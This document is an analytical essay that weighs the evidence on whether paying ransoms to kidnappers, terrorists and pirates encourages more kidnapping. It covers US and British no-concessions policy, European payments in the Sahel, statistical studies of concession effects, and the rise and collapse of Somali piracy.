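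The Reagan administration clearly broke the no-concessions policy when it secretly sent arms to Iran, which was supposed to persuade its allies in Lebanon to release American hostages. They released a few, but kidnappers also took more people, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages to trade. The policy seems to have become firmer since then. Jenkins cites a count by Brandt and colleagues in which kidnappers won concessions in 23% of American cases between 1978 and 2000, and in 11% between 2001 and 2013. Some of those concessions came from other governments.

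British law is stricter with families. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who provides money knowing or having reasonable cause to suspect that it may be used for terrorism can go to prison for up to 14 years. The Act has no exception for relatives. Since 2015, it has also been a crime for insurers to reimburse a ransom that they know or have reason to suspect went to terrorists. Insurers can still cover ransoms that go to ordinary criminals, so the law is narrower than the ban on selling kidnap insurance that Jenkins describes. Britain therefore combines a no-concessions policy with a ransom ban that applies only when the kidnappers are terrorists.

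### Americans in foreign prisons

A foreign government can also arrest Americans on false or exaggerated charges to use them as bargaining chips. The United States handles these cases separately from kidnappings. The Secretary of State decides whether a detention is wrongful, and presidents have sometimes exchanged prisoners to free wrongfully detained Americans. In December 2022, the United States released the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout in return for Brittney Griner, a basketball player whom Russia had jailed for carrying cannabis oil.

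Such exchanges may encourage more detentions. *Former US Marine held in Russia for more than 4 years* (Finley and Lee, 2026) reports that arrests of Americans in Russia have become more common, raising concern that Russia is collecting people to trade. But relations between the two countries collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Russian police might have arrested more Americans even without the exchanges. There seems to be no systematic study of whether exchanges lead to more detentions. Such a study would need data on how many Americans visit each country and which arrests there had nothing to do with bargaining.

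Since 2025 the United States has tried to deter these detentions with the threat of penalties. The White House's *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad*, an executive order of September 2025, lets the Secretary of State label a country a "State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention". The label can lead to financial sanctions, entry bans, export controls, cuts in aid and a ban on travelling there with an American passport. In the kidnapper's formula, this raises the punishment without changing the chance of payment. States are easier to punish than gangs because they have exports to lose and officials who want to travel.

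The State Department first applied the label "state sponsor of wrongful detention" to Iran, on 27 February 2026, in a statement that Iran Watch's *Iran Designated as a State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention* (2026) reproduces. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so nobody will be able to separate the label's effect from the attack's. Afghanistan received the label in March, according to the Associated Press. The Taliban had already released several Americans in 2025, as CNN (2026) notes, so later releases would not necessarily show that the label worked. In November, ABC News' *Trump administration says it's weighing new penalties against China over jailed Americans* (2026) reported that Beijing had not seriously negotiated over two American researchers, and that labelling China remained an option.

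Russia released two Americans in 2026, Robert Gilman in August and Stephen Hubbard in October, and President Donald Trump said that the United States had handed over nobody in return for either. Russia may still have got something else. The Jamaica Gleaner's *American freed after over 4 years behind bars* (2026) notes that Hubbard was released while Trump was taking a series of actions meant to benefit Moscow. To have the new label removed, a country is supposed to free its American detainees, change its leadership or policy and give credible assurances, but the president can also remove it whenever he likes. A government could therefore detain an American and trade him for relief from the penalties.

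### Do kidnappers take fewer Americans and Britons?

In 2012 David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take American or British hostages, almost certainly because they knew they would get no ransom. Two large studies give this little support, since both found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), written for the US Military Academy at West Point, covers 1,485 cases of Westerners kidnapped by armed groups and pirates since 2001. It defines Westerners as citizens of OECD countries, which include Turkey and South Korea. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington research institute New America, covers 1,185 hostages between 2001 and 2016.

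The table shows New America's four highest counts. The last column divides each by the country's population in 2010.

| Country | Policy | Hostages, 2001–2016 | Hostages per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses | 225 | 0.7 |
| Italy | Reportedly pays | 148 | 2.5 |
| France | Reportedly pays | 143 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | Refuses | 137 | 2.2 |

Of the nationalities compared, Americans were taken hostage most often, which makes refusing concessions look ineffective. Their rate relative to population was the lowest, which suggests that refusing is very effective, but Britain also refuses concessions and its rate is the same as France's. Neither comparison is sound, because most Americans and Italians are never anywhere they are likely to be kidnapped. A sound comparison would require the number of people of each nationality who were exposed to that risk, which nobody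 has.

Victim counts alone don't show which nationality is at greater risk. Suppose 10,000 Americans and 1,000 Italians work in a dangerous country, and kidnappers take 50 Americans and ten Italians. Most of the victims are American, but each Italian runs twice the risk. If there were 2,500 Italians instead, each would run a slightly lower risk than an American. Even a full list of foreign residents would not be enough to compare risks, since a diplomat in a guarded compound is much harder to kidnap than an aid worker in a village. Loertscher and Milton found French victims spread over 14 African countries, but that may only be because France's colonial past left many French people living there.

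The counts are also uncertain. New America lists 225 American hostages and the West Point study lists 168, although West Point's overall total is larger. Obama (2015), in *U.S. Government's Hostage Policy Review Statement*, gave a figure of more than 80 since September 2001. A single incident can also change the ranking. Without the 22 Italians whom rebels in Niger kidnapped together in 2006, Italy would rank below Britain in the West Point figures instead of above it.

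Loertscher and Milton tried to work around the missing number by comparing growth rates. Jihadist kidnappings of Westerners rose sharply after 2010. If the kidnappers had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those countries' citizens should have grown faster than the general trend. They did not clearly grow faster for any of the six countries with the most victims, and France, which the press often accused of paying, showed no discernible rise. The test is sensible but weak, because only a very large shift in targeting would stand out in numbers this small. Jihadists took only 42 French people in 14 years, and seven of them were members of one family and its party in Cameroon in 2013.

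Better evidence comes from how kidnappings happen. Many kidnappers seem to take whichever foreigner they come across, and those who learn a victim's nationality only afterwards cannot have chosen the victim because of a government's policy. In Nigeria in 2015, gunmen who seized an Argentine agricultural engineer in a field confused "South America" with "American" when he tried to explain where he came from. Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary, had lived in Timbuktu for years before armed groups captured the city in 2012 and one of them took her. In 2003 an Algerian group kidnapped 32 European tourists. A United Nations committee described months of preparation, but an Algerian newspaper reported that the group had stopped the tourists to steal their vehicles.

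Some kidnappers do plan their attacks. In 2001, 21 members of the Abu Sayyaf Group sailed 300 miles across Philippine waters to raid a resort popular with foreign divers, though they attacked the wrong resort. Other kidnappers sell their hostages to another group. The man who seized three Spanish aid workers in Mauritania in 2009 passed them on to al-Qaeda's North African branch and later described himself as a businessman. A kidnapper who sells hostages has good reason to learn which nationalities he can sell. Loertscher and Milton found evidence of such transfers for only 5% of jihadists' Western hostages, but think the real share is higher.

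Opportunistic capture also limits what any comparison of nationalities can show. If kidnappers cannot tell a French aid worker from an American one, a French ransom makes both worth seizing. Ransoms could then cause many extra kidnappings without creating any difference between the French and American figures. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge that ransoms may encourage groups to kidnap more widely. Their evidence counts against the idea that refusing protects a country's own citizens, but it is little help in judging whether paying endangers everyone. Brandt and colleagues, who tried to estimate the effect of concessions over time, concluded that refusing did protect Americans and Britons.

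### What happens to the hostages

In March 2013, kidnappers in Syria seized Federico Motka and David Haines, two aid workers travelling together near the Turkish border. The same group held both men in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, went free in May 2014. Four months later, the Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British.

The wider figures follow the same pattern. The next table gives Loertscher and Milton's results for hostages of jihadist groups. The rows do not add up to 100%, because some hostages escaped, were rescued, died in other ways or were still missing.

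| Nationality | Number taken | Killed by captors | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 38 | 47% | 16% or 18% (the study gives both) |
| British | 25 | 32% | 24% |
| French | 42 | just over 15% | 69% |
| German | 34 | 0% | 50% |
| Italian | 27 | 7% | 81% |
| Turkish | 119 | 13% | 85% |

Jihadists killed 12% of all their non-American Western hostages, about a quarter of the rate for Americans. New America also found that Americans fared worse. In its separate count, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State held 16 continental Europeans in Syria, and 14 came home. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity.

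### Is the policy to blame, or hostility?

Jihadists had reasons unrelated to ransoms for killing Americans and Britons. The two countries had invaded Iraq and fought in Afghanistan, and Jenkins believes that hostility to the United States was a major cause of the American deaths. Seven of the hostages killed by the Islamic State's predecessors in Iraq were American soldiers, whom those groups would probably have killed whatever the US ransom policy. Excluding them reduces the American death rate from 47% (18 of 38 hostages) to 35% (11 of 31), which is still nearly three times the rate for other Westerners.

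Americans also tended to be held by the groups that killed the largest share of their hostages. The Islamic State and its predecessors killed 45% of their Western hostages, excluding a group of 77 Turks whom they released, while the Taliban and al-Qaeda's North African branch each killed 9%. New America counts 15 Americans among the Islamic State's hostages. If each group had killed Americans at its usual rate, roughly nine of the 38 would have died instead of 18. So the mix of captors explains perhaps a third of the gap between Americans and other Westerners, and probably less, since the American deaths raise the 45% figure.

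France helps test the hostility explanation. Al-Qaeda's North African branch named France as its principal enemy, and al-Qaeda's central leadership also threatened the country, yet jihadists released more than two-thirds of their French hostages. Loertscher and Milton consider the reported ransoms a plausible reason. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Nicolas Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America found that 12 of the 16 French deaths in its records came after that attempt, and blames the new policy. But jihadists were also kidnapping more Westerners by then, and New America doesn't compare death rates before and after the change. At least five of the 12 deaths resulted from rescue attempts or threats of them.

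Rescue is the main alternative when a government will not pay, and it is dangerous. In the West Point data, eight of the 42 hostages whom someone tried to rescue from jihadists (19%) died in the attempt, compared with 5% for hostages of other groups. In December 2014, American forces in Yemen tried to free Luke Somers, an American, and Pierre Korkie, a South African, but both died. Korkie's captors had been due to release him within hours for a ransom of $200,000.

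The evidence from ordinary criminals and other non-jihadist armed groups is mixed. They killed 6% of their British hostages, compared with 32% for jihadists, although the British government refused to pay either. The difference could reflect weaker hostility or payments by families and employers, since British law bars ransoms only to terrorists. The same kinds of group killed 15% of Americans and 3% of everyone else. American families could pay too, so something besides money seems to have counted against Americans. A later article, *Prisoners and Politics* (Loertscher and Milton, 2017), found that nationality, occupation and the type of group all affected a hostage's fate. The effect of nationality, however, combines the effects of a government's ransom policy and its wars.

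Britain's refusal to pay and the captors' hostility may also have worked together. Motka left Syria before the United States began bombing the Islamic State in August 2014, while Haines was still there when the group started killing Westerners on camera. Refusing to pay may keep hostages in captivity longer, and their captors' hostility may then affect how they are treated. On that reading, Haines died both because Britain did not pay and because his captors hated Britain, and no statistical method could neatly separate the two effects. The policy probably raised the risk for Americans and Britons held by jihadists, though by less than the raw figures suggest.

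If captors kill 12% of hostages whose governments pay and 47% of those whose governments refuse, refusal would have to prevent about 74% of kidnappings to keep the number of murdered hostages from rising. If the policy causes only half of that gap, refusal would have to prevent about 59%. Brandt and colleagues' estimate that concessions brought 64% to 87% more kidnappings would imply a fall of only 39% to 47% if concessions stopped. This calculation covers only jihadist captors and leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransoms, who might well outnumber the hostages.

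### Why captors may disregard the policy

Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Remote tribes or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings in his figures, and they are unlikely to have followed statements from Washington. Better-informed kidnappers would have noticed the arms sales to Iran and the exchange for Bergdahl. They might also wonder about Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist whom al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate released in 2014 after 22 months. Qatar negotiated his release and had reportedly helped arrange ransoms for Europeans. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid for Curtis, but speculation continued.

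Jenkins thinks indifference is probably the most important of the three. Some kidnappers want something from the local government and take an American because they expect Washington to put pressure on it. Others, holding hostages of several nationalities, may kill an American to frighten the governments or families of the rest into paying quickly, so an American whom nobody will ransom can still help them make money. After al-Qaeda's North African branch kidnapped five French citizens in Niger in 2010, Osama bin Laden wrote that it should demand France's withdrawal from Afghanistan instead of a ransom.

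None of this means that the United States should start paying. Jenkins thinks it should not, even though he has helped families and companies that paid. A government that frees convicted prisoners in exchange for hostages undermines its own courts, and one that changes its foreign policy for them lets kidnappers overrule elected officials. Jenkins also proposes measuring ransoms by the number of assault rifles they would buy. New America answers that kidnapping Westerners brought the Islamic State only a small part of its income, and that governments can cut off terrorists' money without causing hostages' deaths. That answer is weaker for groups without income from oil or taxes.

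## European ransoms and kidnapping in the Sahel

Al-Qaeda's North African branch depended heavily on ransoms. It grew out of the Algerian group that kidnapped 32 European tourists in 2003, and it later spread south into the Sahel, the dry belt of Africa below the Sahara. The ransom for the tourists was reportedly €5 million, or about €160,000 each, according to Walther and Laskaris in *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*. By 2014, the ransom for a single European could reach $10 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sahelistan loot*. Because the group relied on ransoms and they grew so large, the Sahel is a strong test of whether concessions encourage kidnapping.

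### Who paid, and who denied it

The best-known estimate of the total comes from a July 2014 New York Times investigation, which estimated that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had taken in $125 million or more from kidnapping since 2008, including $66 million in 2013. US Treasury figures add up to about $165 million for the same period. The reporter, Rukmini Callimachi, interviewed former hostages, negotiators, diplomats and officials in ten countries and concluded that European governments had paid nearly all of the money through intermediaries, sometimes disguising it as development aid.

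Walther and Laskaris describe the whole $125 million as European money for hostages in the Sahel, but the total includes non-European money and payments to groups outside the Sahel. The news site Rappler, drawing on the same investigation, reported that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen received nearly $30 million, partly from Qatar and Oman, and that Somalia's al-Shabaab received $5.1 million from Spain. That leaves about $90 million for al-Qaeda's North African branch.

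The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why al Qaeda Needs Donations More Than Ransoms* (2013) includes an earlier, smaller tally by the journalist Serge Daniel. He counted €13 million from two French companies, €9 million from Spain, €3 million from Austria and €3 million to €5 million from Canada. By his account, the French money came from employers rather than the state, so a no-concessions policy would not necessarily have stopped it.

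Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland all denied ever paying ransoms, and so did Areva, a French nuclear company whose workers al-Qaeda had kidnapped in Niger. But a former senior French intelligence official told the news agency AFP that governments and companies paid "in almost every case", in money, prisoners or arms. He spoke anonymously, so his claim is hard to check, but a government that has paid has reason to deny it. The exact sums are more doubtful than the payments themselves, because intermediaries may keep a share and kidnappers may exaggerate what they received to raise the price of the next hostage.

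### Promises not to pay

In June 2013 the leaders of the G8, which included France, Germany, Italy and Canada, declared that they unequivocally rejected ransom payments to terrorists. In January 2014 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 2133, which called on all states to keep terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions and to secure the safe release of hostages. The resolution did not specify what a government should do when it could do only one of these, and neither the resolution nor the G8 declaration set a penalty for paying.

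*Paying terrorist ransoms* (Davis and Wilner, 2022) points out that the payments continued. French media reported that France paid €20 million for four of the nuclear workers, who came home four months after the G8 declaration. According to New America, France also paid the Islamic State in 2014.

*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reports that UN conventions against particular terrorist methods, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, produced no measurable fall in those attacks, and attributes this to the lack of any means of enforcement. The G8 and UN commitments not to pay ransoms had the same weakness, although the comparison is loose because the conventions forbid attacks rather than payments. Governments, like families, were also tempted to pay because other people would bear most of the harm. The G8 pledge also did not bind Spain, Switzerland,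 Qatar or Oman, which were not members.

### France tries to stop paying

France resolved to pay fewer ransoms in 2010, three years before the G8 declaration, when President Nicolas Sarkozy called that July's failed Germaneau raid a "major turning point". If France had then stopped paying, researchers could have compared kidnappings of French citizens before and after, a much better test than comparing France with Britain.

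But France never clearly stopped paying ransoms. Kidnappers seized the nuclear workers in Niger within two months of the raid. If the reports are right, they received a large ransom three years later, and kidnappers would have been right to doubt Sarkozy's word. The change in policy may still have contributed to the French deaths that New America counts after 2010. If it did, France suffered failed rescues and reprisals for refusing to pay, without convincing kidnappers that it would refuse.

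Walther and Laskaris say the hostage's death has been the most likely outcome of rescue attempts in the Sahel. Worldwide, the hostage was killed in only about one in five attempts to rescue Western hostages from jihadists. Attempts in the Sahel may be more dangerous for hostages because rescuers have to cross long stretches of open country where guards can see them coming.

### Estimating how many kidnappings follow a concession

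The strongest statistical evidence that concessions lead to more kidnapping comes from two studies by economists and political scientists at the University of Texas at Dallas. Both cover terrorist kidnappings worldwide, not only in the Sahel. In *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) used monthly and quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 2005. They treated kidnappings, aircraft hijackings and other hostage incidents as three separate series. For each, they examined how the number of new incidents changed after terrorists won concessions, incidents ended violently or people died.

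Brandt and Sandler estimated that each concession led to 2.62 further kidnappings in the long run, compared with 0.59 for hijackings. They found no significant effect for other hostage incidents.

The "long run" figure is the sum of an effect that fades over time. If a concession leads to 0.5 extra kidnappings in the next month, and that number shrinks by a fifth every month, to 0.4, 0.32 and so on, the total is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 extra kidnappings.

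An effect of 2.62 additional kidnappings per concession would be very large. If kidnappers win concessions in one case out of five, ten kidnappings lead to two concessions, which lead to about five more kidnappings. Those five lead to another concession, and so on, until the total reaches about 21. On these assumptions, a policy of never conceding would prevent about half of all kidnappings.

In their 2016 study, Brandt and colleagues looked only at kidnappings, between 1978 and 2013, and divided the victims' countries into three groups. One contained the United States and Britain. Another contained the European Union without Britain. The last contained ten countries known for paying: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which works roughly like this:

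1. **Count the kidnappings** of each group's citizens, month by month.
2. **Allow for chance.** A Poisson distribution gives the probability of each monthly count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is two a month, about 14% of months will have no kidnappings and 5% will have five or more, although nothing has changed.
3. **Let the rate depend on earlier concessions.** In the usual form of such a model, the rate is a baseline multiplied by *e* to the power *b* × *c*, where *c* is the number of recent concessions and *b* measures their effect. If *b* is 0.5, each concession raises the rate by about 65%.
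4. **Look for changepoints**, dates when the whole pattern shifted, such as the end of the Cold War. Suppose a war raises the rate from two a month to six, and most concessions happen during the war. A model without changepoints would blame the concessions for the rise. A model with a changepoint at the start of the war compares wartime months with each other.
5. **Weigh the possibilities.** The Bayesian part starts with a wide range of possible values for the effects and the dates, and uses the data to work out which are most believable. The researchers can then report a middle estimate, the median, and the uncertainty around it.

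The economists used "negotiation success" to mean that the kidnappers obtained a concession. If a negotiator persuaded the kidnappers to free a hostage for nothing, that did not count as a success.

The estimated rise in kidnappings for 2001–2013 ranges from 64% to 87%, depending on the group of countries and the period between changepoints. Jenkins gives some of these estimates: 87% for Americans and Britons, 80% for the European Union after 2006, and 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008. For the whole period from 1978, the estimates were lower, at 26% to 57%.

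Horner (2016), in the university press release *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, reports that Sandler summed up the result as "trading one for one", meaning that each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more kidnapping. This is well below the earlier study's estimate of 2.62, so the two studies agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

The press release also says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay. This is misleading, since the 87% figure is for the American and British group. The model mainly compares each group with itself, when its kidnappers had recently won concessions and when they had not.

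### Did the concessions cause the kidnappings?

Governments are more likely to pay a strong group that can hide a hostage for years, and a strong group is also likely to kidnap more people. Suppose a group doubles the territory it controls, and as a result takes ten hostages a year instead of five and receives two ransoms instead of one. Kidnappings and ransom payments would rise together even if the payments did not encourage any further kidnapping.

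Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, followed 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and compared each group with itself in different years. Changes in how much a group taxed local people or provided services such as schools helped predict whether it kidnapped at all, but not how often. Changes in the territory it held, its links with criminals and its deadliness in combat helped predict both. The finding on taxes fits Gilbert's account of Colombia, where guerrillas kidnapped people who would not pay them.

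A changepoint can account for a sudden shift, such as a coup that leaves half a country without an army. It is less useful for separating the effect of ransoms from that of a group's steady growth over several years. Adjusting for the territory a group holds would not fully solve this problem. If the group spends ransoms on weapons and uses them to capture territory, the adjustment would remove that part of the ransoms' effect from the estimate.

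The next difficulty is how often each group's governments actually gave in. Jenkins reports the rates that the economists recorded.

| Victims' countries | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten paying countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from the ten "paying" countries. After 2001, kidnappers of people from the paying countries won them more often, but only by 13 percentage points, a far smaller gap than the countries' reputations suggest. The former French official said governments and companies almost always paid, but the records include concessions in fewer than one case in four. He may have been thinking only of long negotiations with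 groups like al-Qaeda, while the records also cover hostages who died or escaped early. Many payments also probably never became known.

Payments missing from the data could bias the estimates in either direction. If they are missing at random, some months recorded as free of concessions actually had them, which makes the measured effect too small. But journalists probably look harder for ransoms when kidnappings are frequent. The data would then include more concessions when kidnapping was already high, which would make the effect look too large.

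The numbers are also small. Horner gives 84 American victims since 2001. If the American concession rate of 10.7% is based on these cases, kidnappers won concessions for only nine of them in 13 years. The estimate could change considerably if a few of those nine concessions came just before a bad period in Iraq. The results for the three groups are not independent confirmations, because eight of the ten paying countries were also in the European Union.

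The economists also found that deaths among the terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, and they link this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. This need not contradict Jenkins's view that kidnapping falls when the authorities catch or destroy the kidnappers. A group that loses a few men and recruits more can keep kidnapping, whereas the Tupamaros had almost nobody left in 1972.

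Concessions probably do lead to more kidnapping. The effect appears in both studies and in every group of countries, and it would be strange if ransoms of several million dollars had no influence on people who live by kidnapping. The size of the effect, 64% to 87%, is much less certain. If strong groups both kidnap more and win more concessions, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

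### Why comparisons of nationalities show so little

Studies by Loertscher and Milton and by New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. This seems to contradict the other findings, and Jenkins says resolving the contradiction requires more detailed work. There are at least four ways both sets of findings could be true.

The simplest explanation is that kidnappers respond to ransoms by looking for more foreigners of any nationality. Suppose a group takes 20 French people and 10 Americans in a normal year, and a French ransom encourages it to take 30 French people and 15 Americans the next. The total rises by 50%, but a researcher who only compares nationalities will miss the increase, because two-thirds of the victims are still French.

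The killing of the British hostage Edwin Dyer in 2009 fits this explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations cites his case as an example of what can happen when kidnappers capture Britons or Americans together with people whose governments pay ransoms. His captors seem to have considered nationality when deciding what to do with their hostages, though not necessarily when capturing them.

The size of the ransoms could be another reason. At $5 million a hostage, a 24% chance of payment is worth $1.2 million on average, and an 11% chance is worth $550,000. Both far exceed the cost of a few men and a truck, so a kidnapper who comes across an American has good reason to take him, even if he would prefer a French hostage.

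Some kidnappers apparently preferred hostages whose governments paid ransoms. In an interview on WFDD radio, Callimachi said that members of al-Qaeda's affiliates had told her they preferred French and Spanish hostages, which is direct evidence that they knew which governments paid. But a preference affects the kidnapping figures only if kidnappers can choose between foreigners, and in the Sahel they often could not.

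The third possibility is that kidnappers took more French than American hostages because more French people were in the region. Jenkins adds that Europeans there were easier to capture. As al-Qaeda's branch grew, it would have taken more French hostages and collected more French ransoms, regardless of how its growth was funded. This could link French concessions to French kidnappings in the economists' data even if no kidnapper chose victims by nationality.

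Finally, the economists counted incidents of political kidnapping, whereas Loertscher and Milton counted the people kidnapped. The 32 tourists kidnapped in 2003 would be one incident or a few by the economists' count, so a large group of victims has much more weight in Loertscher and Milton's.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding French and Spanish concessions to the model of American kidnappings. If a French ransom raised the number of Americans taken as much as an American one did, kidnappers would be responding to the general prospect of money. They would be choosing by nationality if only American concessions had this effect.

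If kidnappers mostly take whomever they find, the American and British refusal to pay reduces the total profit from kidnapping, but the benefit is spread over foreigners of every nationality, and Americans get only a small share. David Cohen would then be right that ransoms encourage kidnapping but wrong that kidnappers avoid Americans and Britons. Indiscriminate kidnapping would also help explain why the United States cares so much about what France pays.

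Ransoms paid in the Sahel might also encourage kidnapping in other regions. According to PBS, Callimachi found that three al-Qaeda affiliates coordinated their efforts and followed a common procedure for kidnapping. A ransom paid in Mali could therefore have encouraged a kidnapping in Yemen. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that al-Qaeda directed the kidnappings in Nigeria, but thinks al-Qaeda's success in the Sahel inspired Nigerian groups.

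### Did ransoms pay for more attacks?

Ransoms can also do harm by paying for weapons and fighters. Walther and Laskaris cite the security analyst Wolfram Lacher, who considers kidnapping for ransom the most important factor in the growth of al-Qaeda's branch in northern Mali. They add that the money helped the group win over local leaders and recruit young men in Mali, Niger, Mauritania and Burkina Faso. In 2013 France sent troops to Mali to fight jihadists, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute complained that French money had helped build up the enemy.

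This is a believable account of how the group grew, but it does not show how many attacks a given ransom paid for. Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga tried to measure that in a 2025 study, summarised in *How Much Bang for the Buck?* by the Canadian consultancy Insight Threat Intelligence. They compared two rival jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023, JNIM (an alliance of groups loyal to al-Qaeda) and the Islamic State in the Greater Sahara.

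The study used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose JNIM carries out 100 attacks in the 90 days before it receives a ransom and 130 in the 90 days after, while a rival that received nothing goes from 80 to 90. The method assumes that JNIM's attacks would also have risen by 10 without the ransom, because of other changes in the region such as the weather or army movements. Subtracting that 10 from JNIM's increase of 30 gives an estimated ransom effect of 20 attacks.

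Lohse and Nyga found a short-term rise in the number or intensity of attacks after two ransoms to JNIM, though not in every case. Their method assumes that, without the ransom, attacks by JNIM and a rival group would have changed by the same amount. That is a strong assumption to make about rivals, and an offensive against either group could easily break it. So could a deal that freed prisoners as well as paying money, because JNIM would also have gained fighters.

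Ninety days is also a short time. A group that receives several million dollars might spend it on a campaign two years later, or on salaries for years, and the study would miss both. Lohse and Nyga warn that they had few cases and could not fully account for the groups' other income. Their result is some evidence that ransoms can finance violence quickly, but nobody could use it to estimate how many lives refusing a particular ransom would save.

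### From foreign hostages to local ones

Kidnapping in the Sahel has changed greatly since European governments made the payments that Callimachi investigated. Walther, a geographer, and Laskaris, a former American ambassador to Chad and Guinea, examined nearly 58,000 violent events in 17 West African countries between January 2000 and June 2024. They found that most victims of kidnapping for ransom were Westerners until the end of the 2010s. Jihadists then turned to local people, and abductions and forced disappearances have risen about twentyfold since JNIM formed in 2017.

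The twentyfold rise includes more than ransom kidnappings. A "forced disappearance" may be the work of soldiers who want no money, and some of the people whom armed groups abduct are recruits or suspected informers. Westerners may also never have been the majority of victims, even in the early data. A herder's kidnapping in 2008 may have gone unrecorded, whereas newspapers all over the world report the kidnapping of a Swiss tourist. Still, the increase is so large that better reporting is unlikely to explain all of it.

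ADF Magazine's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026) attributes the kidnappers' switch to local victims mainly to a sharp fall in the number of foreigners living or travelling in the region. Travel warnings caused this displacement, not a no-concessions policy. It suggests that if Europe had refused to pay from the start, some kidnappers might have given up, but others would probably have turned to local victims sooner, perhaps with less money and fewer weapons.

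Kidnappers of local people work along main roads and in villages, and usually release their victims soon after taking their motorbikes, phones, food and animals or collecting a ransom. A European government's promise not to pay ransoms does not deter them. A ransom ban like the one Nigeria's Senate considered might have more effect, but the police would have to enforce it in places where jihadists are often the strongest authority.

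Walther and Laskaris write that the joy of families whose relatives come home leads "inevitably" to somebody else's suffering. The evidence doesn't support "inevitably", because on the economists' own figures a concession raises the expected number of kidnappings, but some ransoms will lead to none. Walther and Laskaris don't blame families for paying, and they think giving in is the best hope of getting a hostage back alive in a region so large and poorly policed.

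Foreign hostages have become rarer, but ransoms for them can still be large. In October 2025 the United Arab Emirates allegedly paid $50 million and delivered military equipment to free Emirati hostages from militants linked to al-Qaeda in Mali. If the reports are correct, this one deal brought the kidnappers 40% as much ransom money as the New York Times had traced to all of al-Qaeda's branches between 2008 and 2014. Militants in Mali would have learned more about whether foreigners were still worth kidnapping from that payment than from any G8 declaration.

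## Somali piracy and insured kidnapping, where ransoms stayed legal

Somali pirates, like al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, made millions of dollars from foreign hostages. Most of the money came from shipping companies, which could legally pay and usually did. Somali piracy collapsed between 2011 and 2013 while the companies were still paying, so routine payment is not enough to keep a crime growing.

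### Ransoms and hijackings rose together

For decades, Somalis hijacked a few ships a year and released the crews after a few months for low six-figure sums. Anja Shortland, the economist who analysed Colombia's kidnapping boom, writes in The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business* that piracy escalated after nervous negotiators offered a million dollars or more to get crews home sooner. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reported that the average ransom rose 36-fold in the five years to 2010. Some of that increase may reflect the capture of more valuable ships, such as the supertanker Sirius Star.

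In 2008 pirates took 815 sailors hostage off Somalia and in the Gulf of Aden, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Pirate attacks off Somalia already surpass 2008 figures* (2009). That was over 90% of hostages taken at sea worldwide, so most of the 49 ships the Chamber counted as hijacked that year were probably taken there.

The table's hijacking figures for later years come from the European Union's naval mission, as reported in EU NAVFOR (2012) and Bruxelles2's *0 boat hacked off Somalia in 2013. Hope it lasts!* Most of the other figures come from *The Economic Cost of Somali Piracy, 2012* (Bellish, 2013), a report for the research project Oceans Beyond Piracy.

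| Year | Ships hijacked | Ransoms paid | Average ransom | Average captivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 46 | no figure | about $2.5 million | no figure |
| 2010 | 47 | 44 | $4.0 or $5.4 million | over 5 months |
| 2011 | 25 | 31 | $5.0 million | 6 to 8 months |
| 2012 | 5 | 8 | $4.0 million | over 10 months |
| 2013 | 0 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Some of these numbers are rough. The 2009 ransom is calculated as half the 2011 figure, because The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* says the average doubled between those years. For 2010, Bellish's text gives $5.4 million but a chart in the same report implies $4 million, so the average may have peaked in 2010 or 2011. Bellish also counts more hijackings than the EU (28 in 2011 and 20 in 2012), perhaps because he includes smaller boats, but both counts show a steep fall.

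Between 2010 and 2012, shipowners paid 83 ransoms and pirates hijacked 77 ships by the EU's count, or just under 100 by the highest counts. Some of the ransoms were for ships hijacked before 2010, but most hijackings evidently still ended in payment. A ransom ban is supposed to lower the chance of payment, yet that chance stayed high throughout the collapse of piracy.

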